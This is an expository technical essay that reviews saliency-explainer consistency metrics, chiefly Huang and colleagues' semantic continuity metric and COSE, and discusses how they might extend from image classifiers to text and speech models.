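# Extending explanation-consistency metrics from image classification to text and speech models

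## What an explanation-consistency metric measures

An explanation-consistency metric measures whether a machine-learning model's decisions on similar inputs receive similar explanations. The explanations come from an explainer, a separate piece of software that scores how much each part of an input mattered to the model's output. Most work on such metrics has focused on image classifiers. For example, *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (Huang, Mezzi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a metric for images and left text and speech for future work.

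Text classifiers have the same problem. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a one-sentence review that calls a horror film forgettable and "more gory than psychological", then praises its Friday-night excitement and its "milla power". Replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" leaves the classifier's label and confidence the same but changes the explanation considerably. In the original review, the explainer marks "forgettable", "horror" and "gory" among the important words. In the reworded review, "highly", "and" and "milla" take their place, although all six words appear in both versions. Only the first explanation would lead a reader to conclude that the complaints about the film weighed heavily in the decision.

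A search procedure picked those two swaps because they changed the explanation, so the case shows that such a change is possible but not that it is typical. Paraphrases that were not selected for this effect can also change explanations. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that a stability score for explanations of BERT, a 2018 language model, fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 when the test sentences were paraphrases. The drop was small but statistically significant on 200 samples (p = 0.021).

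### Saliency maps and the explainers behind them

An explainer's scores form a saliency map. For an image, the map is a grid with one number per pixel, usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. For a text, it is a list with one number per word or per token, which is a word or word fragment that the model processes as a unit.

The simplest explainer uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A high value marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot. A text model turns each token into a vector of numbers (its embedding), so the explainer adds up the absolute derivatives over that vector for each token.

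A gradient reads zero wherever the model's output has levelled off, even if the feature did all the work of getting it there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fixed this with Integrated Gradients, which starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, or a zero embedding) and accumulates the gradient along the straight line to the real input $x$:

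$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If a one-variable model's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $x = 0$ returns 1. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

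*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside an image network, at its last convolutional layer. This layer holds a stack of small grids that respond to different visual patterns. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting heatmap is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for the networks VGG and AlexNet.

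The remaining explainers need no access to the model's internals. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes random subsets of the words (or greys out patches of the image) and records the model's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, with the least altered copies counting most in the fit. A word's weight in that sum is its score.

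*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on a game-theory rule for dividing a payout among players. SHAP adds the input's features one at a time, measures how much each addition changes the model's expected output, and averages those changes over every possible order. It averages over orders because a feature's effect in a non-linear model depends on which features are already present. Exact calculation is rarely practical, so most implementations approximate it.

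RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs a model on many randomly masked copies of an image. A pixel's score is the model's average confidence over the copies in which that pixel is visible.

LIME, RISE and the sampling versions of SHAP use randomness, so two runs on the same input can return slightly different maps. Any consistency score for these methods includes that noise. Running the explainer twice on an unchanged input shows how large the noise is.

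### Four choices

Write $f$ for the model, $E$ for the explainer, $x$ for an input and $\tilde{x}$ for a similar one. A consistency metric is then, in nearly every case, an average over many pairs of

$$D\big(E(f,x),\; a(E(f,\tilde{x}))\big)$$

where $a$ is an alignment, which puts the parts of one map in correspondence with the parts of the other, and $D$ is a saliency distance, a number for how far apart the two maps are. Whoever builds the metric has to decide which inputs count as similar, whether the model's output must stay the same, what the alignment is, and which distance to use.

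These steps are fairly easy with images. One can flip the picture, brighten it, turn it by one degree or add faint noise. A picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the change preserves the label, and the experimenter can make it as small as they like. Checking the output takes one more run of the model, and *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) includes only pairs whose prediction stayed the same in its consistency measure. A change of brightness needs no alignment, because row 40, column 60 is the same spot in both pictures. For a flip or a rotation, *COSE* reverses the operation on the changed picture's explanation map before comparing the two maps. Many distance measures can compare two grids of equal size. *COSE* bases its distance on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines the means, variances and covariance of the two grids and reaches 1 when they are identical.

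Still, Huang and colleagues cite image experiments in which the test's result depended so much on the combination of perturbation and distance that a researcher could choose one that favoured the outcome they wanted.

Text cannot be changed as slightly as an image can. A pixel's brightness can move from 120 to 121, but a vocabulary is a finite list, and no word lies one per cent of the way from "tedious" to "exasperating". An experimenter can make small changes to the embeddings inside the model, which form a continuous space, but the result usually corresponds to no word that anyone could type. The smallest possible change to the text itself is to a letter or a word, and whether that is a small change in meaning depends on the task. In another example from Ivankay and colleagues, "Clinton" replaces "Rumsfeld" in a news item about Romania's pitch for an American military base. A topic classifier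 still correctly files the item under World, with confidence 0.97 instead of 0.99. The swap makes little difference to the topic, but it changes the correct answer for a system asked whom the Romanians were lobbying.

A metric that requires only that the label stay the same can miss large changes in the model's confidence. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that starts with "a sometimes tedious film", which the classifier labels Negative with confidence 0.98. Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" lowers the confidence to 0.97. After two more replacements the text reads "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the label is still Negative but the confidence is 0.57. The metric would accept the first and last texts as a pair, although it is not obvious that the explanation should stay the same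 when the confidence has fallen so far.

Alignment is the hardest part of applying the metric to sentences. Ivankay and colleagues don't let their procedure insert or delete tokens, because that would change the length of the map. Sinha and colleagues found that even one-for-one swaps can change it, since the model's tokeniser may break a replacement word into several pieces. They rejoin the pieces and keep the score with the largest magnitude. There is no such fix for freer rewordings. "The film was tedious" has four words and "I found the film a bit of a bore" has nine. "Tedious" presumably corresponds to "bore", or perhaps to "a bit of a bore", in which case someone must decide whether to add those five scores together, and what to do with "I found".

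A recording can again be changed by small amounts, since loudness varies continuously, but differences in timing cause difficulty. At 16,000 samples per second, a three-second sentence is a list of 48,000 numbers. The same sentence spoken in two and a half seconds is a list of 40,000, and sample 30,000 may well fall in a different word. If software sped the recording up evenly, one could stretch the map back as one would with a resized picture. But when people talk faster, pauses and vowels tend to shrink more than consonants, so the alignment has to follow the individual sounds.

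### Correlation and rank correlation

Once two maps are aligned, most of the text literature compares them by correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes Pearson's correlation of the ranks. Kendall's version counts the pairs of words that are in the same order in both maps, subtracts the number in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs.

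They can disagree badly. Suppose an explainer returned these scores on two runs:

| | a | sometimes | tedious | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Run B | 3 | 2 | 20 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.98 because "tedious" dominates both lists. Spearman's is 0.2 and Kendall's is 0 because the three least important words are in a different order. On a long review, where most words score close to zero, rank correlation can largely reflect the order of the unimportant words. Pearson's correlation can't detect a difference in scale, so multiplying every score in one map by ten doesn't change it.

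For the horror-film review, the two explanations had a Pearson correlation of 0.18. Ivankay and colleagues convert a correlation $r$ to a distance using $1 - (r+1)/2$, which gives 0.41 here. On this scale, 0.5 means uncorrelated and 1 means exactly reversed. Sinha and colleagues instead set negative rank correlations to zero, so a reversed explanation gets the same score as an unrelated one.

### Where consistency sits among other qualities

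Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that a third of 312 papers introducing an explanation method offered only anecdotal evidence for it. They divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. The relevant one here is continuity: "Similar inputs should have similar explanations". Their fuller definition adds that the model should respond to the two inputs in nearly the same way, which is stricter than requiring it to give them the same label.

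The terminology is inconsistent. Nauta and colleagues reserve "consistency" for identical inputs, where the result depends mostly on whether the explainer is deterministic. Lundberg and Lee use the same word for the rule that a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups, uses "continuity" where other authors write "stability" or "robustness". A companion catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also covers agreement between explanations of different models for the same input, with the caveat that such agreement need not reflect quality, since two models may have learned different and equally valid rationales.

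Nauta and colleagues list faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, separately from consistency, under the name correctness. An explanation can be consistent without being faithful. For example, an explainer could give the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0, for every text and model. The maps for any two reviews would match exactly when aligned by position, so the explainer would be perfectly consistent, but it would return the same map for an untrained network. Tests of faithfulness detect this problem. One scrambles the model's weights and checks that the explanation changes. The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how fast the model's confidence drops. For most reviews, deleting an opening "a" will not change that confidence.

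Nauta and colleagues recount work showing that saliency maps can look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces the outlines in a picture without running the classifier. An edge detector should still score well on consistency, because flipping the picture also flips its outlines. For this reason, some image metrics, including COSE, also measure sensitivity, or whether explanations change when the model's output does.

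### Explainer fault and model fault

A low score is harder to interpret. In the horror-film case, the explainer may have been unstable while the model used the same words in both versions. Or the model may have relied on "gory" in one version and "arousal" in the other, and still produced the same label. If so, the explanations are accurate, and their inconsistency reflects the model's erratic behavior.

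Dembinsky and colleagues point out that an odd heatmap can come from a bad explanation of a good model or a good explanation of a bad one, so inspecting the heatmap will not show which is at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues found that almost every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty model from a faulty explanation method, so they turned to axioms. Ivankay and colleagues treat inconsistency as a failure of faithfulness, on the assumption that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. That inference works only if the model used the same evidence for both inputs, which a matching label does not establish.

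To test whether fragile models alone were to blame for unstable explanations, Sinha and colleagues included a version of BERT that they had trained to withstand adversarial word swaps. They report that they could still shift explanations on the more robust models, which is some evidence that fragility isn't the only cause. The model may still contribute, though, because this training rewards keeping the same label, and a model can do that while changing how it reaches that label.

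The clearest way to tell whether an inconsistency comes from the explainer or the model is to test the explainer on a model whose reasoning is already known, which Nauta and colleagues call a white box check. Suppose a classifier adds up one fixed weight per word. Replacing "excitement" with "arousal" doesn't change the contribution of "gory", so if the score for "gory" changes, the explainer is wrong. Nobody knows the reasoning of a large network in this way, so the practical substitute is to run several explainers on the same pair of inputs. If only one explanation shifts, that suggests the explainer is the cause, and if all of them shift, that suggests the model is. Even this is weak evidence when the explainers share part of their method, as the gradient-based ones do.

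## The semantic continuity metric for images

Huang and colleagues compare a reference image with a series of images that differ from it by increasing, measured steps, rather than with a single altered copy. They check whether the saliency maps become less similar to the reference map in the same order. They call this property semantic continuity and summarize it as "similar semantics should have similar explanations".

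Their hypothesis is that a slight change in the input should come with a slight change in the explanation, and that the further an input moves from the reference, the further its explanation should move as well. The first part is consistency in the ordinary sense. Only the second part, which is a rather different property, appears in the formulas.

### From a perfect classifier to a real one

Definition 1 assumes a classifier that makes no mistakes. It starts from a reference image $x_0$ and a variation that the experimenter can apply at any strength $\theta$, where $\theta_0$ leaves the image as it is. Strength $\theta_i$ produces the image $x_i$, and $E_i$ is the saliency map for the model's output on $x_i$. In this notation, the published formula (1) reads

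$$\theta_j-\theta_0 > \theta_i-\theta_0 \;\Rightarrow\; D(E_j,E_0) > D(E_i,E_j)$$

The last term is almost certainly a slip. The published version uses the distance between the maps of the two changed images, but the hypothesis concerns distance from the reference map, so the term should be $D(E_i,E_0)$.

The two versions can disagree in either direction. Suppose a saliency map has only two pixels, $D$ is straight-line distance, and the reference map is (0, 0). If the next two maps are (5, 0) and (4, 0), the distance from the reference falls from 5 to 4, which contradicts the hypothesis. The published formula is still satisfied, because it compares 4 with the distance of 1 between the two later maps. If the maps are instead (3, 0) and (0, 4), the distance from the reference rises from 3 to 4, as the hypothesis predicts, but the published formula compares 4 with 5 and fails. When $x_i$ is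 the reference itself, the formula requires $D(E_j,E_0)$ to exceed $D(E_0,E_j)$, which is the same number. Huang and colleagues measure from the reference in both experiments and in Definition 4, so the error does not affect their results, but code that copies the published formula will compute a different quantity.

Even the corrected version penalizes the explainer for the classifier's faults. If a classifier does not respond as a circle turns into a triangle, a faithful explainer may return nearly the same map at every step, and it would fail the test because it reflects the classifier accurately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and replace Definition 1 with three others that treat the images, the classifier and the explainer separately.

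Definition 2 concerns the images. The variation now runs from one class, A, to another, B, and the real number $\theta$ records how far along an image is. A hypothetical perfect perceiver $H$ judges every image. Its probabilities for A and B must add up to 1, and its probability for B must rise with every increase in $\theta$:

$$\theta_j > \theta_i \;\Rightarrow\; P(H(x_j)=B) > P(H(x_i)=B)$$

This rules out many common image perturbations. Rotation, for example, is not a semantic variation in this sense, because a triangle rotated by ten degrees is no closer to being a circle.

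No perfect perceiver exists, so anyone who applies Definition 2 needs a substitute. Image-editing researchers have since worked on a similar problem, because an edit controlled by a strength slider should also progress steadily. *SliderEdit++* (2026) shows a judge two frames in random order and scores the pair 1 only if the judge finds the edit stronger in the later frame. It also measures how smoothly the frames change and weights that score by the overall strength of the edit, since a slider that did nothing would otherwise score as perfectly smooth. For *Kontinuous Kontext* (2025), 20 volunteers compared 40 pairs of edit sequences and picked the smoother of each pair, as a comparison for computed measures such as the largest jump between neighbouring images. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) uses a prompted model to check the whole sequence for images that suddenly resemble the original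 again and for long stretches without change, and regenerates those images for up to three rounds. This check only confirms movement away from the original, whereas Definition 2 also requires movement towards B.

Definition 3 puts the classifier in the perceiver's place. Write $P_B(x)$ for the classifier's confidence that $x$ belongs to class B. The classifier is semantically continuous on a given reference image if $P_B$ rises with every increase in $\theta$. Definition 4, for the explainer, leaves $\theta$ out and uses only the classifier's confidence:

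$$P_B(x_s) > P_B(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; D(E_s,E_0) > D(E_t,E_0)$$

The more confident the classifier is of B on an image, the further that image's map must be from the reference map, regardless of the image's position in the series. The metric therefore no longer penalizes the explainer when the classifier does not detect a pair of glasses until they are half drawn.

Other metrics often use the model's output as a filter. COSE keeps only pairs with the same prediction, and one metric in DFKI's catalogue requires similar logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities. Definition 4 allows the confidence to change and uses that change to measure how much the explanation should have changed.

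### What Definition 4 leaves open

Suppose the classifier's confidence in B is 0.03 on the reference image and falls to 0.02 after the first step. Definition 4 then requires the reference map to be further from itself than the second map is from it, which is impossible because the reference map's distance from itself is zero. So no explainer can satisfy the definition on a series in which the confidence drops below its starting value. A correlation is less strict, because one misordered pair among many lowers the score only a little.

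More seriously, the definition constrains only the order of the saliency distances, not their size. Confidences of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 with saliency distances of 1, 90 and 91 satisfy it perfectly, although the explanation changed drastically between the first two images and the classifier gave them almost the same confidence. The definition therefore misses the kind of inconsistency that a metric should detect.

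An explainer can even pass without explaining anything. Suppose it sets every pixel to the classifier's confidence in B, so that each map is a uniform grey. As the confidence rises, the grey moves steadily away from the reference grey, and the distances are in perfect order even though the maps do not show where the glasses are.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, limit the size of the change instead. They call an image $\tilde{x}$ similar to $x$ if the two images lie within a distance $\rho$ of each other and the logits for the predicted class differ by at most $\delta$. They average the distance between the two saliency maps over such images, so a large change in the map raises the score and counts against the explainer. They include the second condition because a model may treat images very differently even when they look alike. In one of their examples,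 the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies when uniform noise of up to 0.05 was added, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

Their method is less strict in practice than as defined, because they choose a high $\delta$ to capture a broad set of images, and the resulting condition is not much stronger than requiring the label to stay the same. They also train a separate image generator for each input. The training loss as printed reaches zero only when the logit has fallen by at least $\delta$, which is the reverse of the stated condition. Still, the definition itself addresses what Definition 4 misses.

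Comparing each map with its neighbour can also reveal jumps. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) does this with measurements of a growing fatigue crack, which form a graded series without artificial editing. Its continuity score is the average SSIM between consecutive maps. Like other consistency scores, it needs an accompanying sensitivity test.

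### Two distances on a four-pixel heatmap

Huang and colleagues use two distances between saliency maps. One of them, mean squared deviation (MSD), is the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between two maps.

Wasserstein distance treats each map as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. It can be applied to heatmaps in two ways. The first places the sand on the image, with more on high-scoring pixels, and moves it from pixel to pixel. The second ignores pixel positions and measures how far the scores in one map must shift along the number line to match those in the other. For two maps of equal size, the second distance can be computed by sorting both lists of scores and averaging the absolute differences between scores of the same rank.

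Take a reference map with four pixels in a row, scored 1, 0, 0, 0:

| Changed map | MSD | Wasserstein over positions | Wasserstein over scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |

MSD gives the same result whether the highlight has moved by one pixel or by three. Wasserstein distance over positions distinguishes these cases, but it usually requires both maps to have the same total, which hides the fading of the highlight in the last row. Wasserstein distance over scores reflects the fading but not the movement. The paper names only the "first Wasserstein distance" between saliency maps, without specifying which version, although the results give a clue.

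### Triangles and circles

In the first experiment, a proof of concept, Huang and colleagues used a small convolutional network with two hidden layers to distinguish grey-scale triangles from circles. Its test accuracy was 100%, so they could assume a perfect classifier and apply Definition 1. They made three kinds of image series: an equilateral triangle slowly rotating, a triangle or circle fading until it is indistinguishable from the background, and a circle gradually becoming a triangle.

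They then computed Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, not between two saliency maps but between two lists with one entry per image, the strength of the variation and the saliency distance from the reference. A Kendall correlation of 1 means that every increase in the variation went with an increase in the saliency distance. These are the Kendall correlations, with a dash where there was no significant result:

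| Series | Distance | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, first 30° | MSD | 0.833 | – | 0.967 |
| | Wasserstein | 0.383 | – | 0.733 |
| Contrast | MSD | 0.887 | 0.580 | 0.999 |
| | Wasserstein | 0.788 | 0.580 | 0.926 |
| Circle to triangle | MSD | 0.947 | 0.633 | 0.586 |
| | Wasserstein | 0.784 | 0.633 | 0.523 |

The rotation figures cover only the first 30 degrees because the distance cannot increase indefinitely. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a rotation of 120 degrees (the paper gives 60), so its saliency map should eventually return to its original state.

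Changing the distance cuts RISE's score for rotation from 0.833 to 0.383. Rotating a heatmap moves its pixel scores but hardly changes their values, so Wasserstein distance over scores would stay near zero at every angle, and the correlation would mostly pick up noise. Wasserstein distance over positions should have risen fairly smoothly as the highlights moved. Huang and colleagues therefore probably used the version over scores, which is a poor choice for rotation with any explainer.

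In the rotation test, Huang and colleagues do not turn the changed picture's map back before comparing it with the original, whereas COSE does. If an explainer marks the same three edges at every angle, its map moves away from the reference simply because the triangle has moved. If the maps were turned back, that explainer's saliency distance would stay near zero, leaving no rise to correlate. The test therefore checks whether the explanation follows the shape. This is useful to know, but rotating the shape doesn't change its semantics. LIME returned the same map at every angle and received no score, though Huang and colleagues note that other settings might have improved its result.

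Grad-CAM's near-perfect score of 0.999 for contrast is less impressive than it looks, because an edge detector would do just as well. The detector's output fades in proportion to the contrast, so its distance from the reference map grows at every step.

The same series shows why the choice of correlation matters. On Pearson's correlation with MSD, Grad-CAM scores 0.879 and falls behind RISE at 0.941. MSD squares the differences, so a map that fades by 10, 20 and 30 per cent moves away from the reference in the proportions 1, 4 and 9. The order is perfect, but the distance grows along a curve rather than a straight line, which lowers Pearson's correlation. If the hypothesis is about order, as Huang and colleagues state, Kendall's or Spearman's correlation is the appropriate measure.

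Only the circle that becomes a triangle would qualify as a semantic variation under Definition 2, and for that variation the ranking reverses, with RISE first and Grad-CAM last. Grad-CAM returned empty maps for the first few images, presumably because it sets negative totals to zero, and its saliency distance dropped slightly towards the end. Huang and colleagues still thought Grad-CAM's maps looked the best of the three.

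### Adding glasses to faces

The second experiment applies Definitions 2 to 4 to a harder task, telling faces with glasses from faces without. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 training images with the image generator Stable Diffusion, removed unrealistic ones by hand, and trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from scratch. The network classified all 100 test images correctly.

Huang and colleagues then took 48 of the test faces without glasses and added glasses to each in 20 even steps, for 1,008 images including the originals. They used InterFaceGAN and SEGA, which can strengthen one attribute of a picture while preserving the others. Each tool served as both the variation function and the stand-in for the perfect perceiver, so its slider position defined how far an image had moved towards "with glasses". This is circular, and the slider was sometimes wrong, as the last face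 in some series still didn't convincingly wear glasses. They discarded most of these series after inspecting them, but kept several to see how explainers behave when Definition 2 fails.

For the results they picked four series, one for each combination of right or wrong and positive or negative. In the true positive, glasses appear and the classifier recognises them. In the false negative, glasses appear and it doesn't. The other two series end in frames without lenses, which Huang and colleagues count as no glasses. The classifier accepts the frames as glasses in the false positive and rejects them in the true negative. (Plenty of people would call empty frames glasses, so it is debatable which of these two is the mistake.) KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the scores from a sample of masked inputs, joins the other three explainers. The Kendall correlations here are between the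 change in the classifier's confidence and the saliency distance:

| Series | Distance | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | MSD | 0.863 | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.758 |
| | Wasserstein | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.795 | 0.716 |
| False positive | MSD | 0.779 | – | 0.923 | – |
| | Wasserstein | 0.600 | – | 0.923 | – |
| False negative | MSD | 0.863 | 0.421 | 0.795 | 0.884 |
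| | Wasserstein | 0.884 | – | 0.808 | 0.886 |
| True negative | MSD | – | 0.617 | 0.847 | 0.695 |
| | Wasserstein | – | 0.617 | 0.807 | 0.758 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is "undoubtedly" the most continuous explainer by these statistics, followed by KernelSHAP, RISE and LIME. That conclusion is too strong, because with MSD Grad-CAM leads in only two of the four series. RISE leads in the true positive series and KernelSHAP in the false negative. Grad-CAM's advantage is that none of its values is below 0.79, while each of the other explainers has at least one series without a significant result.

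Four series are also a very small sample for ranking explainers. The dataset has 48, but the paper reports neither averages over them nor how much the correlations vary between faces. The significance tests add little reassurance because they treat the 21 images in a series as independent, when each is a slightly edited version of the one before. Two quantities that both drift upwards will correlate even if they are unrelated.

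Judging the maps by eye, Huang and colleagues ranked KernelSHAP first, followed by RISE, Grad-CAM and LIME. They describe this ranking and the metric's as "mostly in agreement", but the two agree mainly in placing LIME last. Grad-CAM is third by eye and first by the metric, and Kendall's correlation between the two rankings is 0.33.

The true negative helps to explain the disagreement. The classifier's confidence stayed low and stable throughout that series. KernelSHAP kept marking both eyebrows, while Grad-CAM's maps mostly shifted between two patterns. A reader who wants similar explanations for similar decisions would prefer KernelSHAP here. But Grad-CAM has the higher Kendall correlation with either distance, because its shifts happened to line up better with the small changes in confidence. This example shows the weakness of Definition 4. Because the correlation depends only on the order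 of the changes, it can favor a method whose maps visibly jump.

In the false positive, the saliency distances of every explainer except Grad-CAM became erratic once the classifier's confidence had levelled off, although the maps still looked consistent to Huang and colleagues. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a difference between 0.998 and 0.999 counts as much as a larger one. When confidence is nearly constant, a perfect score would require trivial differences between maps to follow trivial differences in confidence.

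Some of those trivial differences are probably sampling noise. Huang and colleagues ran their explainers with DIANNA, an open-source explanation library whose demonstration of RISE uses 5,000 random masks. They do not report how much two RISE maps of the same face differ, so readers cannot tell whether RISE failed on the true negative because its explanations were inconsistent or because it used too few masks.

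### Steering the result

Hedström (2020) ran the image experiments in which a suitable choice of perturbation and distance could steer the result, for *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at the Swedish university KTH. According to Huang and colleagues, the experiments changed images by adding Gaussian noise, rotating, shifting, and latent sampling, which varies the hidden code from which a generative model produces an image. The distance measures included maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples as distributions, and Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much an explanation may change per unit of change in the input.

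Huang and colleagues cite the thesis as a reason for a more rigorous test, but their own results are open to the same manipulation. Someone promoting LIME could report the circle-to-triangle series with Pearson's correlation and Wasserstein distance, where LIME (0.667) ranks ahead of Grad-CAM (0.644) and RISE (0.527). With MSD on the same maps, LIME still scores 0.667 but ranks last, behind RISE (0.916) and Grad-CAM (0.671). Someone promoting Grad-CAM could report the contrast series and omit the circle-to-triangle one.

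Publishing every combination, as Huang and colleagues do, at least lets readers see this. It would be better to choose the distance before running the experiment and justify it by the kind of change involved. For example, a distance that ignores position is unsuitable for a rotation test. Hedström (2024), in *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024*, describes a wider version of the problem, in which researchers compare explainers with several metrics and get conflicting results. The tutorial treats evaluating the metrics as a separate research task.

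### What a text or speech version would need

Huang and colleagues describe their approach as generic for any data modality, but they do not go into how to extend it to text or speech. The definitions do settle what such an extension would need:

1. Two classes, with every input between them belonging to one or the other. The perceiver's two probabilities must add up to 1, so a film review on its way from praise to complaint may not pass through a neutral or meaningless stage.
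2. A deterministic way to make an input of any chosen strength. A language model that rewrites a review "a little more harshly" may produce a different text each time, so the experimenter would have to fix its output.
3. A judge who can confirm that each step has come closer to B. For a recording that changes from calm to angry speech, this probably means human listeners.
4. A model that gives a confidence in B for every input. A sentiment classifier does. A speech recogniser returns a transcript, and someone has to decide which of its many probabilities to use.
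5. An explainer that scores every element of the input.
6. A distance between each map and the reference map, which for a reworded sentence or a slower recording requires an alignment first.

The faces experiment also relies on features other than the glasses staying roughly constant, which the definitions don't require. Definition 2 allows the background or the person's age to change along with the glasses, as long as the glasses become more convincing. InterFaceGAN and SEGA limit such changes, so the pixels away from the eyes stay comparable between steps. It is harder to make a complaint harsher without replacing some of its words, and part of the saliency distance then comes from the new words rather than from a change in how the model judged the text.

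## COSE and noise-based stability scores

To compute COSE, Daroya and colleagues alter an image or the classifier once and check whether the saliency map changes when, and only when, the prediction changes. The method does not need a graded series of images.

Daroya and colleagues alter images in thirteen ways, listed in their supplement. Five are geometric changes that move the image's contents, such as flips, shifts of up to 32 pixels and rotations of up to 135 degrees. The other eight are photometric changes, such as blurring or a change in brightness, which leave everything in place. Every classifier in the study was trained on images altered in the same ways. Earlier metrics used inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Daroya and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify any expectation about the explanation for such inputs. Applying the same safeguard to text would require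 training the classifier on reworded sentences.

### Consistency, sensitivity and the harmonic mean

Consistency covers every combination of a picture $x$ and a change $t$ that leaves the prediction as it was. It is the average similarity of the two maps over those $N$ combinations:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f(x)=f(t(x))}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(E(f,x),\;a_t(E(f,t(x)))\big)$$

The alignment $a_t$ undoes a geometric change on the map and does nothing for a photometric one.

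Sensitivity covers the cases where the prediction differs, and it uses $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$, so that a bigger difference between the maps earns a higher score. Some of these cases come from altered pictures. Others come from the classifier itself. Daroya and colleagues save copies $f'$ of it during training and compare their maps with those of the finished version wherever the two disagree about a picture. With $M$ cases in all,

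$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{M}\Big[\sum_{f(x)\neq f(t(x))}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(E(f,x),a_t(E(f,t(x))))\big)+\sum_{f(x)\neq f'(x)}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(E(f,x),E(f',x))\big)\Big]$$

SSIM is the product of two fractions:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B+C_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The left-hand fraction compares the average scores $\mu$ of the two maps. The right-hand fraction uses their variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ to compare how the scores vary across the image. The constants, $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.03$ in the COSE paper, keep the denominators away from zero.

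The four-pixel map from earlier, 1, 0, 0, 0, has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. If the picture is flipped and the explainer still highlights the object, the new map is 0, 0, 0, 1. Compared directly, the two maps have a covariance of −0.0625 and an SSIM of (−0.125 + 0.03) / (0.375 + 0.03), or −0.23. Daroya and colleagues give the range of SSIM as 0 to 1, but a negative covariance can take it below zero. Flipping the new map back makes the two maps identical, so the SSIM is 1. If the highlight had also faded to 0.5, the SSIM after flipping back would be 0.68.

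The COSE paper prints the SSIM constants as 0.01 and 0.03, but SSIM normally uses their squares, 0.0001 and 0.0009. This difference can make unrelated maps look fairly consistent. For two uncorrelated maps with equal means and variances of 0.01, SSIM is 0.04 with the squared constants and 0.60 with the printed ones.

COSE is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\cdot\text{sensitivity}\cdot\text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{consistency}}\times 100\%$$

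A consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give a COSE of 64%, slightly less than their ordinary average of 70%. The difference grows as the two scores move further apart. COSE improves on measuring consistency alone because an explainer that returns the same symmetrical map for everything has a consistency of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

An explanation that only repeats the label can still score high on COSE. In a two-class task, suppose an explainer outputs an all-black map for one class and an all-white map for the other. Flips and brightness changes do not alter the map as long as the label stays the same, so consistency is 1. The SSIM of a black map and a white map is about 0.01, so sensitivity is 0.99 and COSE is 99.5%.

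Sensitivity can also penalize an accurate explanation. In one of Daroya and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a flamingo correctly but labels the altered picture an ibis. It may have relied on the beak both times, in which case a faithful map would hardly change. Text has the same problem. Adding "not" to "a good film" should flip the label, but "good" may well stay among the most important words.

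### The COSE benchmark

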